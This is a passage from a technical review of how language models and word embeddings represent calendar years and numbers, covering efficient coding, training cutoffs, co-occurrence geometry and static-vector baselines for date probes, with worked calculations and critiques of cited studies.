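This report has no comparable counts for durations, so the theory gives no numerical prediction for the ten horizons that Gupta and Shenk studied. Phrases like "next week" are probably more common than "in five hundred years", but that alone doesn't determine the shape of the curve.

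### Training cutoffs and future years

A training set contains text from many years, and this should pull the frequency peak back from the cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. A document from 2015 can mention 2015 or 1990 but rarely 2023. As a rough model, suppose every document mentions its own year most, mentions a year d years earlier 1/(d + 1) times as often, and never mentions the future. If the training data ends in 2023, the most common year depends on how fast the amount of text has grown:

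- 20% a year: 2020
- 10% a year: 2018
- 5% a year: 2015

The reference year should therefore fall some years before the cutoff. Growth would have to be still slower, or the mixture of sources different, to produce the estimates of 2010 to 2012 that Li and colleagues obtained for three models. If the cutoff moved forward by a year and the growth continued, the reference year should also move forward by about a year. Comparing models of the same design with different cutoffs would be a fairly easy way to test this.

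A model could infer a later present from verb tense than from these frequencies. Documents written in 2022 and 2023 may be too few to make those years the most common, but they are enough for the model to learn that people write about 2021 in the past tense. This would explain why van Adrichem and colleagues found current years close to the cutoff.

Future years are mentioned much less often than past ones, and Dorogovtsev and colleagues couldn't find a reliable curve for their frequency. Under efficient coding, the future's share of the scale equals its share of all mentions. If 5% of the years mentioned in the training text were in the future, the five centuries after 2025 would have to fit into 5% of the scale. This agrees with the finding that models rate pairs of future years as especially similar.

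The year neurons fit the efficient-coding explanation less well. An efficient scale keeps rising from the past to the future and is steepest near the present. Li and colleagues instead found a trough, which gives some past and future years the same value. An efficient code with only one dimension would not do that, though the model could use other neurons to tell past from future.

### A simpler route to the logarithm

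The trough could simply come from neurons that respond to unusual years, which wouldn't require efficient coding. Training teaches a language model to predict probabilities, and how surprising a token is equals the negative logarithm of its probability. If mentions of a year are proportional to 1/d, then

surprise = −log p = log d + constant

If a neuron's activation rose in proportion to how unusual a year is, it would therefore follow the logarithmic formula exactly and be lowest for the present year. It would also be higher for future years than for equally distant past years.

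The same calculation for integers gives a surprise of 0.773·log n plus a constant. Any power law gives a logarithm, whatever its exponent, so an explanation based on surprise would remove the mismatch with the measured compression. The main evidence against this explanation is that Cacioli's frequency-matched nouns showed no such gradient, so surprise alone probably doesn't shape the distances between numbers. He did not run this control for calendar years.

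The activations that Li and colleagues already have could be used to test whether neurons that respond to years track surprise or distance from the present. Pollmann and Baayen found peaks in the frequency curve at culturally important dates. A neuron that tracks surprise should therefore be less active for years like 1789 and 1945 than for the years around them. There should be no such dips if the neuron tracks distance from the present.

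### Does a transformer have limited capacity?

Efficient coding needs a limit on resources. Park and Pillow note that without one, the problem often has no definite answer, because the code can be made arbitrarily precise. In animals, greater precision takes more energy and more cells. A transformer has no comparable energy limit on its activity, and in normal use its activations contain no random noise.

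Interference between features in superposition could act like noise. Llama and Qwen models also rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so they can't gain room indefinitely by making the vectors longer. It is unclear whether these limits are tight enough to matter for a quantity as simple as a year.

In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) looked for signs of a limit by measuring how much each number's activation varied across five carrier sentences. In animals, the error in judging a quantity grows in proportion to the quantity, so he expected the activations to vary more for larger numbers. In all three models, they varied slightly less. He concludes that training on text produces the geometry of biological number codes but not their noise, probably because transformers lack the biological constraints.

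However, the comparison seems to use the wrong benchmark. Constant noise on a logarithmic scale already produces errors that grow in proportion to the number, so we should expect the spread to stay constant. Between 1 and 1,000, the spread over the whole activation fell by 19% to 27%, but by only 3% to 6% once Cacioli had removed the average effect of each sentence. Along the main number direction, it fell by 44% to 77%. If that direction is logarithmic, errors in the number itself would still grow roughly as n^0.8 to n^0.9, which is not far from the biological pattern.

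Cacioli also found that the spread was larger for more frequent numbers, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. He suggests this is because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. But all his test numbers above 10 were multiples of five, and frequency and size are hard to separate among these. The spread across sentences also reflects differences in meaning, not just noise, so it is a poor measure of the resolution that the theory is about.

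### Frequency effects without a limit

A capacity limit may not be necessary. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, showed that ordinary training alone can favour common features. They analysed networks that only multiply their input by matrices, and trained them to reproduce small patches of photographs. The networks had the capacity to reproduce every patch perfectly. But they learned each component of the images at a rate proportional to its standard deviation, so they were still more sensitive to common components than to rare ones when training stopped.

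This answers the objection about capacity, but it also weakens the prediction. The networks should become more sensitive to common features, but not necessarily in proportion to their frequency, so a logarithm no longer follows from a 1/n frequency. This extra sensitivity should also fade with longer training. Researchers could check this with Pythia, whose developers released copies of the models saved throughout training. If compression of numbers or years came only from unfinished learning, it should weaken in the later copies.

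### Changing the frequencies and retraining

All the evidence from language models so far is correlational. Small numbers are common and models represent them farther apart, but small numbers also have fewer digits, come first when people count and appear in different kinds of sentences. As Cacioli acknowledges, showing that frequency causes the wider spacing would require training models on text with altered number frequencies.

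Benjamin and colleagues shifted the hue of every pixel in a large set of photographs by 90 degrees and trained a new network on the result. Its sensitivity to hue shifted correspondingly. When they instead rotated all the photographs by 45 degrees, the networks became more sensitive to diagonal lines and less sensitive to horizontal and vertical ones, but some of the original preference remained. They traced this remainder partly to the networks' rectangular grid. Both frequency and network design therefore affected the code. For numbers in a language model, the split into digits and tokens might have a similar effect to the grid.

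No one appears to have published an experiment that varies how often numbers or years occur in a language model's training text. A first test would need only a small transformer trained on artificial text, with the sentences and arithmetic held fixed while the frequency of each number changes. The information-maximising code would be linear if all numbers were equally common, and logarithmic if the frequency of each number n were proportional to 1/n. A stricter test would make numbers around 700 the most common. The code should then be finest near 700, which neither the number of digits nor the order of counting would predict.

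One could remove enough training documents to make 1850 the most frequently mentioned year, leaving the rest unchanged. If frequency determines the reference year, the minimum in the similarity ratings should move to about 1850. If the minimum stayed near the cutoff, the model would have to get its reference year from something else, such as verb tense or the words that appear near years.

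## What word co-occurrence alone produces

A text that mentions 1914 often mentions 1918 too, but rarely 1740. Counts of which words appear near each other therefore contain a rough timeline. These counts are also enough to compute a static embedding for each word, a vector that stays the same in every context. If these vectors form the same shapes that researchers find inside large language models, the shapes alone are not evidence that a model has learned anything about time beyond word co-occurrence.

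### From counts to vectors

To count co-occurrences, one moves a window along a text and records which words fall inside it together. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j appear together, and P(i) and P(j) the probabilities of the words on their own. Two unrelated words would appear together with probability P(i) · P(j). The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the actual probability with this one:

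PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

It is 0 for unrelated words and 0.69 for words that appear together twice as often as chance would predict.

Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, learns vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. It never computes a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, but Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that one of its standard versions implicitly factors such a table. The dot product of a word's vector and a neighbouring word's vector approximates the two words' PMI, shifted by a constant.

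Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work with a close relative of the PMI that always stays between −2 and 2:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) · P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) · P(j)]

To factor M, they find its eigenvectors, which are patterns across the whole vocabulary. Each has an eigenvalue λ, whose size measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Coordinate n of word i is then √|λₙ| times the word's value in pattern n, and the embedding keeps only the strongest patterns. If it keeps them all and none of the eigenvalues is negative, the dot product of two vectors is exactly M(i, j). The squared distance between two words is then

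‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = M(i, i) + M(j, j) − 2 · M(i, j)

Dividing by P(i) · P(j) removes the effect of each word's frequency, so the frequency differences behind the efficient-coding explanation do not directly affect M. Co-occurrence could produce a compressed code only if the relation between nearby years differed from one period to another.

### Why years form a rippled curve

Karkada and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that M depends only on the gap between two years. The years 1700 and 1720 would then be as closely related as 1980 and 2000. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both years by the same amount changes nothing. In Wikipedia, they found that the relation weakens roughly exponentially as the gap grows:

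C(gap) = exp(−gap/σ)

Here σ is the gap at which the relation has fallen to 37% of its maximum.

These two assumptions are enough to derive the embedding. If we rescale the years so that the first is at x = −1 and the last at x = 1, the coordinates are alternating sine and cosine waves:

- coordinate 1: a₁ · sin(k₁x)
- coordinate 2: a₂ · cos(k₂x)
- coordinate 3: a₃ · sin(k₃x), and so on

Each wave has an average of zero and a standard size before the multiplication by aₙ. The amplitudes, with σ in the same rescaled units, are

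aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)]

The frequencies kₙ increase with n, so later waves are faster and weaker. The first two coordinates trace an open loop, and the later ones add ripples. The same applies to the months, except that December is followed by January, so their loop closes into a circle.

For the years 1700 to 2020 and an illustrative σ of 50 years, the first four coordinates would account for about 27%, 18%, 11% and 8% of the variance. The curve spreads over many dimensions even though only one quantity varies along it.

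A linear probe can still recover the year from this curve. In the same example, the first coordinate alone would give an R² of 0.88, and the first and third together would give 0.97. Karkada and colleagues prove a related result for looped sequences like the months, where the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as roughly one over the number of coordinates. They tested the idea on Wikipedia vectors for 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 randomly chosen years at a time, and the training error fell as predicted. The accurate date probes on Llama-2 could therefore be recovering dates from a curve of this kind.

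The derivation also shows how PCA can mislead. In the example, the first coordinate rises until about 1961 and then falls. It changes almost three times as much in the forty years after 1860 as in the forty years before 1960. Someone who plotted only this coordinate might conclude that the model compresses the middle of the twentieth century, although the code treats every period alike. If the range were 1600 to 1920, the turning point would be a century earlier. Researchers who reduce activations to the direction of greatest variation should check for this effect.

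### The match to Wikipedia and to a language model

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues used 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, containing 2.72 billion words, and a vocabulary of the 25,000 most common words. They counted word pairs up to 16 words apart, giving more weight to closer pairs, and then factored the resulting table. The coordinates for the years 1700 to 2020 had the predicted wave shapes. The main departures they describe are small kinks at the two world wars, which appear because so many articles discuss those years.

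They also gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts such as "In the year 1776" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The years formed a similar open loop. Years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 also had similar activations, which the theory doesn't predict. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so these prompts end in the same tokens.

For words that name years, the comparison with the theory is mostly visual, and Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the same corpus. Real co-occurrence tables also have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which the simple version of the theory excludes. They say this is why their predictions usually get the absolute sizes of the waves wrong, though the relative sizes and the frequencies appear to be right.

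Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month analysis on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The gap between two months accounted for 87% of the variance in their co-occurrence. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels. Storan and colleagues caution that many families of words have no such symmetry, and that the theorems concern word embeddings, so whether they also describe a language model's activations has to be tested.

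### Two kinds of compression

Under the exponential formula, M is 1 for a year with itself, so the squared distance between two years is

2 · (1 − exp(−gap/σ))

With σ again at 50 years, this gives:

| Gap in years | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.73 |
| 200 | 1.96 |
| 500 | 2.00 |

The distance between two years levels off as the gap between them grows, so a gap of 500 years produces a distance hardly larger than a gap of 200 does. This is a form of compression, but it is the same everywhere on the timeline and has no reference year. A ten-year gap produces a distance of 0.36 whether it starts in 1600 or in 2000.

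The levelling off also depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that the similarity between activations may encode distance through the shortest path along a curve. Along the curve, each year is the same distance from the next, about 0.20, so two centuries are exactly twice as long as one.

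Li and colleagues describe a different kind of compression, in which the same gap shrinks as the dates recede from the present. Co-occurrence can produce this only if the translation symmetry fails. One way it could fail is for the relation between two years to depend on the ratio of their ages instead of the gap between them. If a is a year's age, counted back from 2025, the formula would be

C = exp(−|log aᵢ − log aⱼ| / c)

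The same theory then applies with log a in place of the calendar year, and the years are evenly spaced along the curve on a logarithmic scale with a reference year. With c = 1, the squared distance is 2 · (1 − smaller age/larger age). The two versions give very different results:

| Pair of years | Relation depends on the gap (σ = 50) | Relation depends on the ratio of ages (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
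| 1600 and 1610 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 1900 and 1910 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2005 and 2015 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 1600 and 1700 | 1.73 | 0.47 |
| 1915 and 2015 | 1.73 | 1.82 |

The Wikipedia results favour the first version, at least between 1700 and 2020. However, the plot of co-occurrence against the gap pools pairs from all periods, so if σ were twice as long in the eighteenth century as in the twentieth, the difference would appear only as extra scatter. Plotting each century separately would be a simple check. Wikipedia may also be a poor guide to the rest of a model's training text, since news articles and web pages deal much more with the present.

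The first kind of compression is enough to explain some behavioural results. Zhang and Rayz found that Qwen3-30B's ratings of how close an event is to a stated present fell almost to zero beyond about 50 years. A symmetric code that levels off would produce the same pattern. But Li and colleagues found that some models rate neighbouring years as least alike near the present, which a symmetric code could not produce.

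### Removing the direct evidence

Embeddings can arrange the months in a circle even without the statistics from sentences that mention two months, such as "open from May to September". Karkada and colleagues showed this by setting M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance, and then computing embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The circle still had the months in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the removed co-occurrence values.

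Many words besides the months follow a seasonal pattern. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". The experiment set 144 of the table's 625 million entries to zero, and such a change affects the pattern less when the vocabulary has more seasonal words. An embedding has to summarise 25,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, so it keeps the strong patterns, and these fill in the missing relations between months. With one dimension for every word, the vectors could in principle reproduce the zeros and lose the circle.

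A smaller version of the experiment recovered the order of the months using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. In further tests, randomly chosen words also helped, but they reduced the error more slowly than seasonal words did.

The abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers edited the table, not the text. Deleting the sentences would also have weakened the links between the months and the other words in those sentences. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for removal from the text itself. It reports that analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" survive even when researchers remove all the word pairs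 in that relation from the corpus.

These results make it harder to trace a code to particular training text. If a researcher deleted every sentence that mentions two years and the retrained model still had its timeline, the timeline could still have come from co-occurrence, because "1789" would still appear near "Bastille" and "1944" near "Normandy". A method that scores each training document individually might also find nothing important, since thousands of documents could each contribute a little. Removing the timeline would probably require changing how a large part of the vocabulary relates to dates. Karkada and colleagues ran the removal experiment only for months and only in static embeddings, so it is unclear how well a large language model would fill in missing relations between years.

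Some codes may depend on a narrower kind of text. Storan and colleagues studied the positions of stars and constellations, which several language models represent in an orderly way. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, the co-occurrence of these names had almost no correlation with their separation in the sky (0.01). In four astronomy books totaling 131,000 words, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. The researchers selected these four from 24 books because they passed this test, so the figures don't show how common such text is. Still, a small amount of text can carry a pattern that is missing from a much larger sample. A reference year could likewise come mostly from one genre, such as news.

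### Are embedding models a window on the corpus?

Li and colleagues looked for the source of temporal compression in three embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector for uses such as search. They embedded every year from 1525 to 2524, each in the form "Year: 1-8-7-4", and measured the cosine between every pair of vectors. A two-dimensional map of the results showed years in the distant past and future in dense clusters. They then tested how well their three measures of distance predicted the cosines:

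| Embedding model | R² of log distance | R² of string distance | R² of reference distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the training corpus has an inherent non-linear temporal structure, which language models build on. They state in the appendix that the reference distance best explains the distances between years in the corpus, but this is true of only two of the three embedding models. For the third, Gemini, the string distance fits slightly better.

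The table seems to rule out a purely symmetric code. If the cosine were exp(−gap/50), the log distance would fit better than the reference distance, with an R² of about 0.33 versus 0.25. In all three embedding models, the reference distance fits better. As with the similarity ratings, though, this suggests a break near the present, or between years starting with 1 and 2, not a logarithmic scale. The string distance fits better than the log distance in every row, which shows how much the spelling of the years matters.

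A more basic objection to treating these results as facts about the corpus is that embedding models are themselves trained neural networks, and some are built from language models. Judging by their names, two of these three belong to the Qwen and Gemini families, which also supplied seven of the twelve models in the similarity task. If training or network design produces the compression, an embedding model would probably have it too, so agreement between the two kinds of model can't show that the structure was already in the text. Karkada and colleagues also used an embedding model, Google's EmbeddingGemma, but they took their statistics directly from Wikipedia and tried to explain the model's geometry with their theory.

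Static vectors computed from counts would be a better basis for Li and colleagues' claim. One could run the same three regressions on them for the years 1525 to 2024. Most future years probably appear too rarely in text to yield reliable vectors, so this test would cover only the past half of the range.

### Dates of death from static vectors

By 2015, researchers had shown that simple word statistics can put names in chronological order. *Time after Time in Words* reports that name co-occurrences were enough to do this for Soviet leaders and U.S. presidents.

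Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used the same idea to check a prominent result about language models. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's list of historical figures, the same kind of linear probe and the same split between training and test items, but replaced the model's activations with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name. The vectors came from three standard collections, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText.

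These averages predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. On the names that GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B reached 0.78 and Pythia-2.8B reached 0.70. Averaging Llama's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave 0.52. So most of Llama's advantage over the static vectors comes from its layers.

An average of word vectors can't tell two people with the same name apart. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Its vectors for people reached an R² of 0.80, nearly the same as Llama-2-7B's 0.82 on the same people. The typical error was 109 years for these vectors and 84 years for Llama.

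This comparison favours the static vectors in two ways, as Barenholtz acknowledges. A language model has to identify the person from the name, while the probe on Wikipedia2Vec starts with the correct article. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list. Only 63% of the people have such a vector, though these people are easier for the language models too. The result still shows that word associations can supply nearly all the accuracy of Llama's date probe once the person is identified.

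### Is it a timeline or a set of centuries?

Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage lies mostly in placing people in the right century, which richer word associations could also achieve because people from the same century share events and vocabulary. A real timeline should also order people within a century, but no representation did this well. The correlation between predicted and true dates within centuries was at most 0.14.

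However, a timeline with errors this large would do no better. Suppose a representation contains each person's true date plus a random error that doesn't depend on the century. Only about 0.4% of the variance in the year of death lies within centuries, so the correlation there should be

r = √[0.004 / (0.004 + (1 − R²)/R²)]

The predictions from this formula are very close to the reported values:

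| Representation | R² overall | Predicted r within centuries | Reported r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, people | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

A representation that only sorted people into centuries would have a correlation of 0. The low values are what we would expect if every representation in the table, static or not, contained a continuous but very blurred timeline, so they are not evidence against one. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for the person's true century, which raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94. A blurred timeline would give about 0.95, because averaging over many people cancels most of the random error.

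A different test separates the models from the static vectors more clearly. Barenholtz divided the people into five periods by year of death, trained probes on four periods at a time and tested them on the fifth. The combined R² for the held-out periods was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the Wikipedia2Vec vectors. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average date. The static vectors that matched Llama on periods included in training therefore did worse on held-out ones. Llama's result is also weak, but the test is hard because the earliest period covers more than two thousand years, and testing on the first or last period requires the probe to predict dates outside its training range.

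Barenholtz also tested how well a linear formula could predict the date information in the activations from the static vectors. Removing the predictable part lowered Llama's R² from 0.78 to about 0.3, while removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect. The date information in the activations and the static vectors therefore overlaps heavily, but this doesn't show that Llama's date information comes from co-occurrence, because any two representations that contain accurate dates would overlap, whatever their sources.

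### What a static baseline cannot test

Barenholtz claims only that accurate probes on new names don't distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack such a model. The largest language model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones may do better on missing periods. But averaged word vectors ignore word order and context, so they probably understate what word associations can provide. Barenholtz recommends that researchers report a static baseline on the same items alongside any probe result.

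The comparison is also weak evidence on whether the code is logarithmic, because its probes, like the original ones, could straighten a curved code. Durations are a further problem because most are phrases, such as "in five hundred years", and averaging word vectors ignores word order, so "a year in five days" has the same average as "five days in a year".

Static vectors also cannot show whether a model uses its temporal code. Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on neuron 3,610 in Llama-2-7B has no equivalent for static vectors, because a static vector has no later layers and produces no answer. Co-occurrence in the training text may well explain how the neuron developed, but finding out what it does requires intervening on the model.
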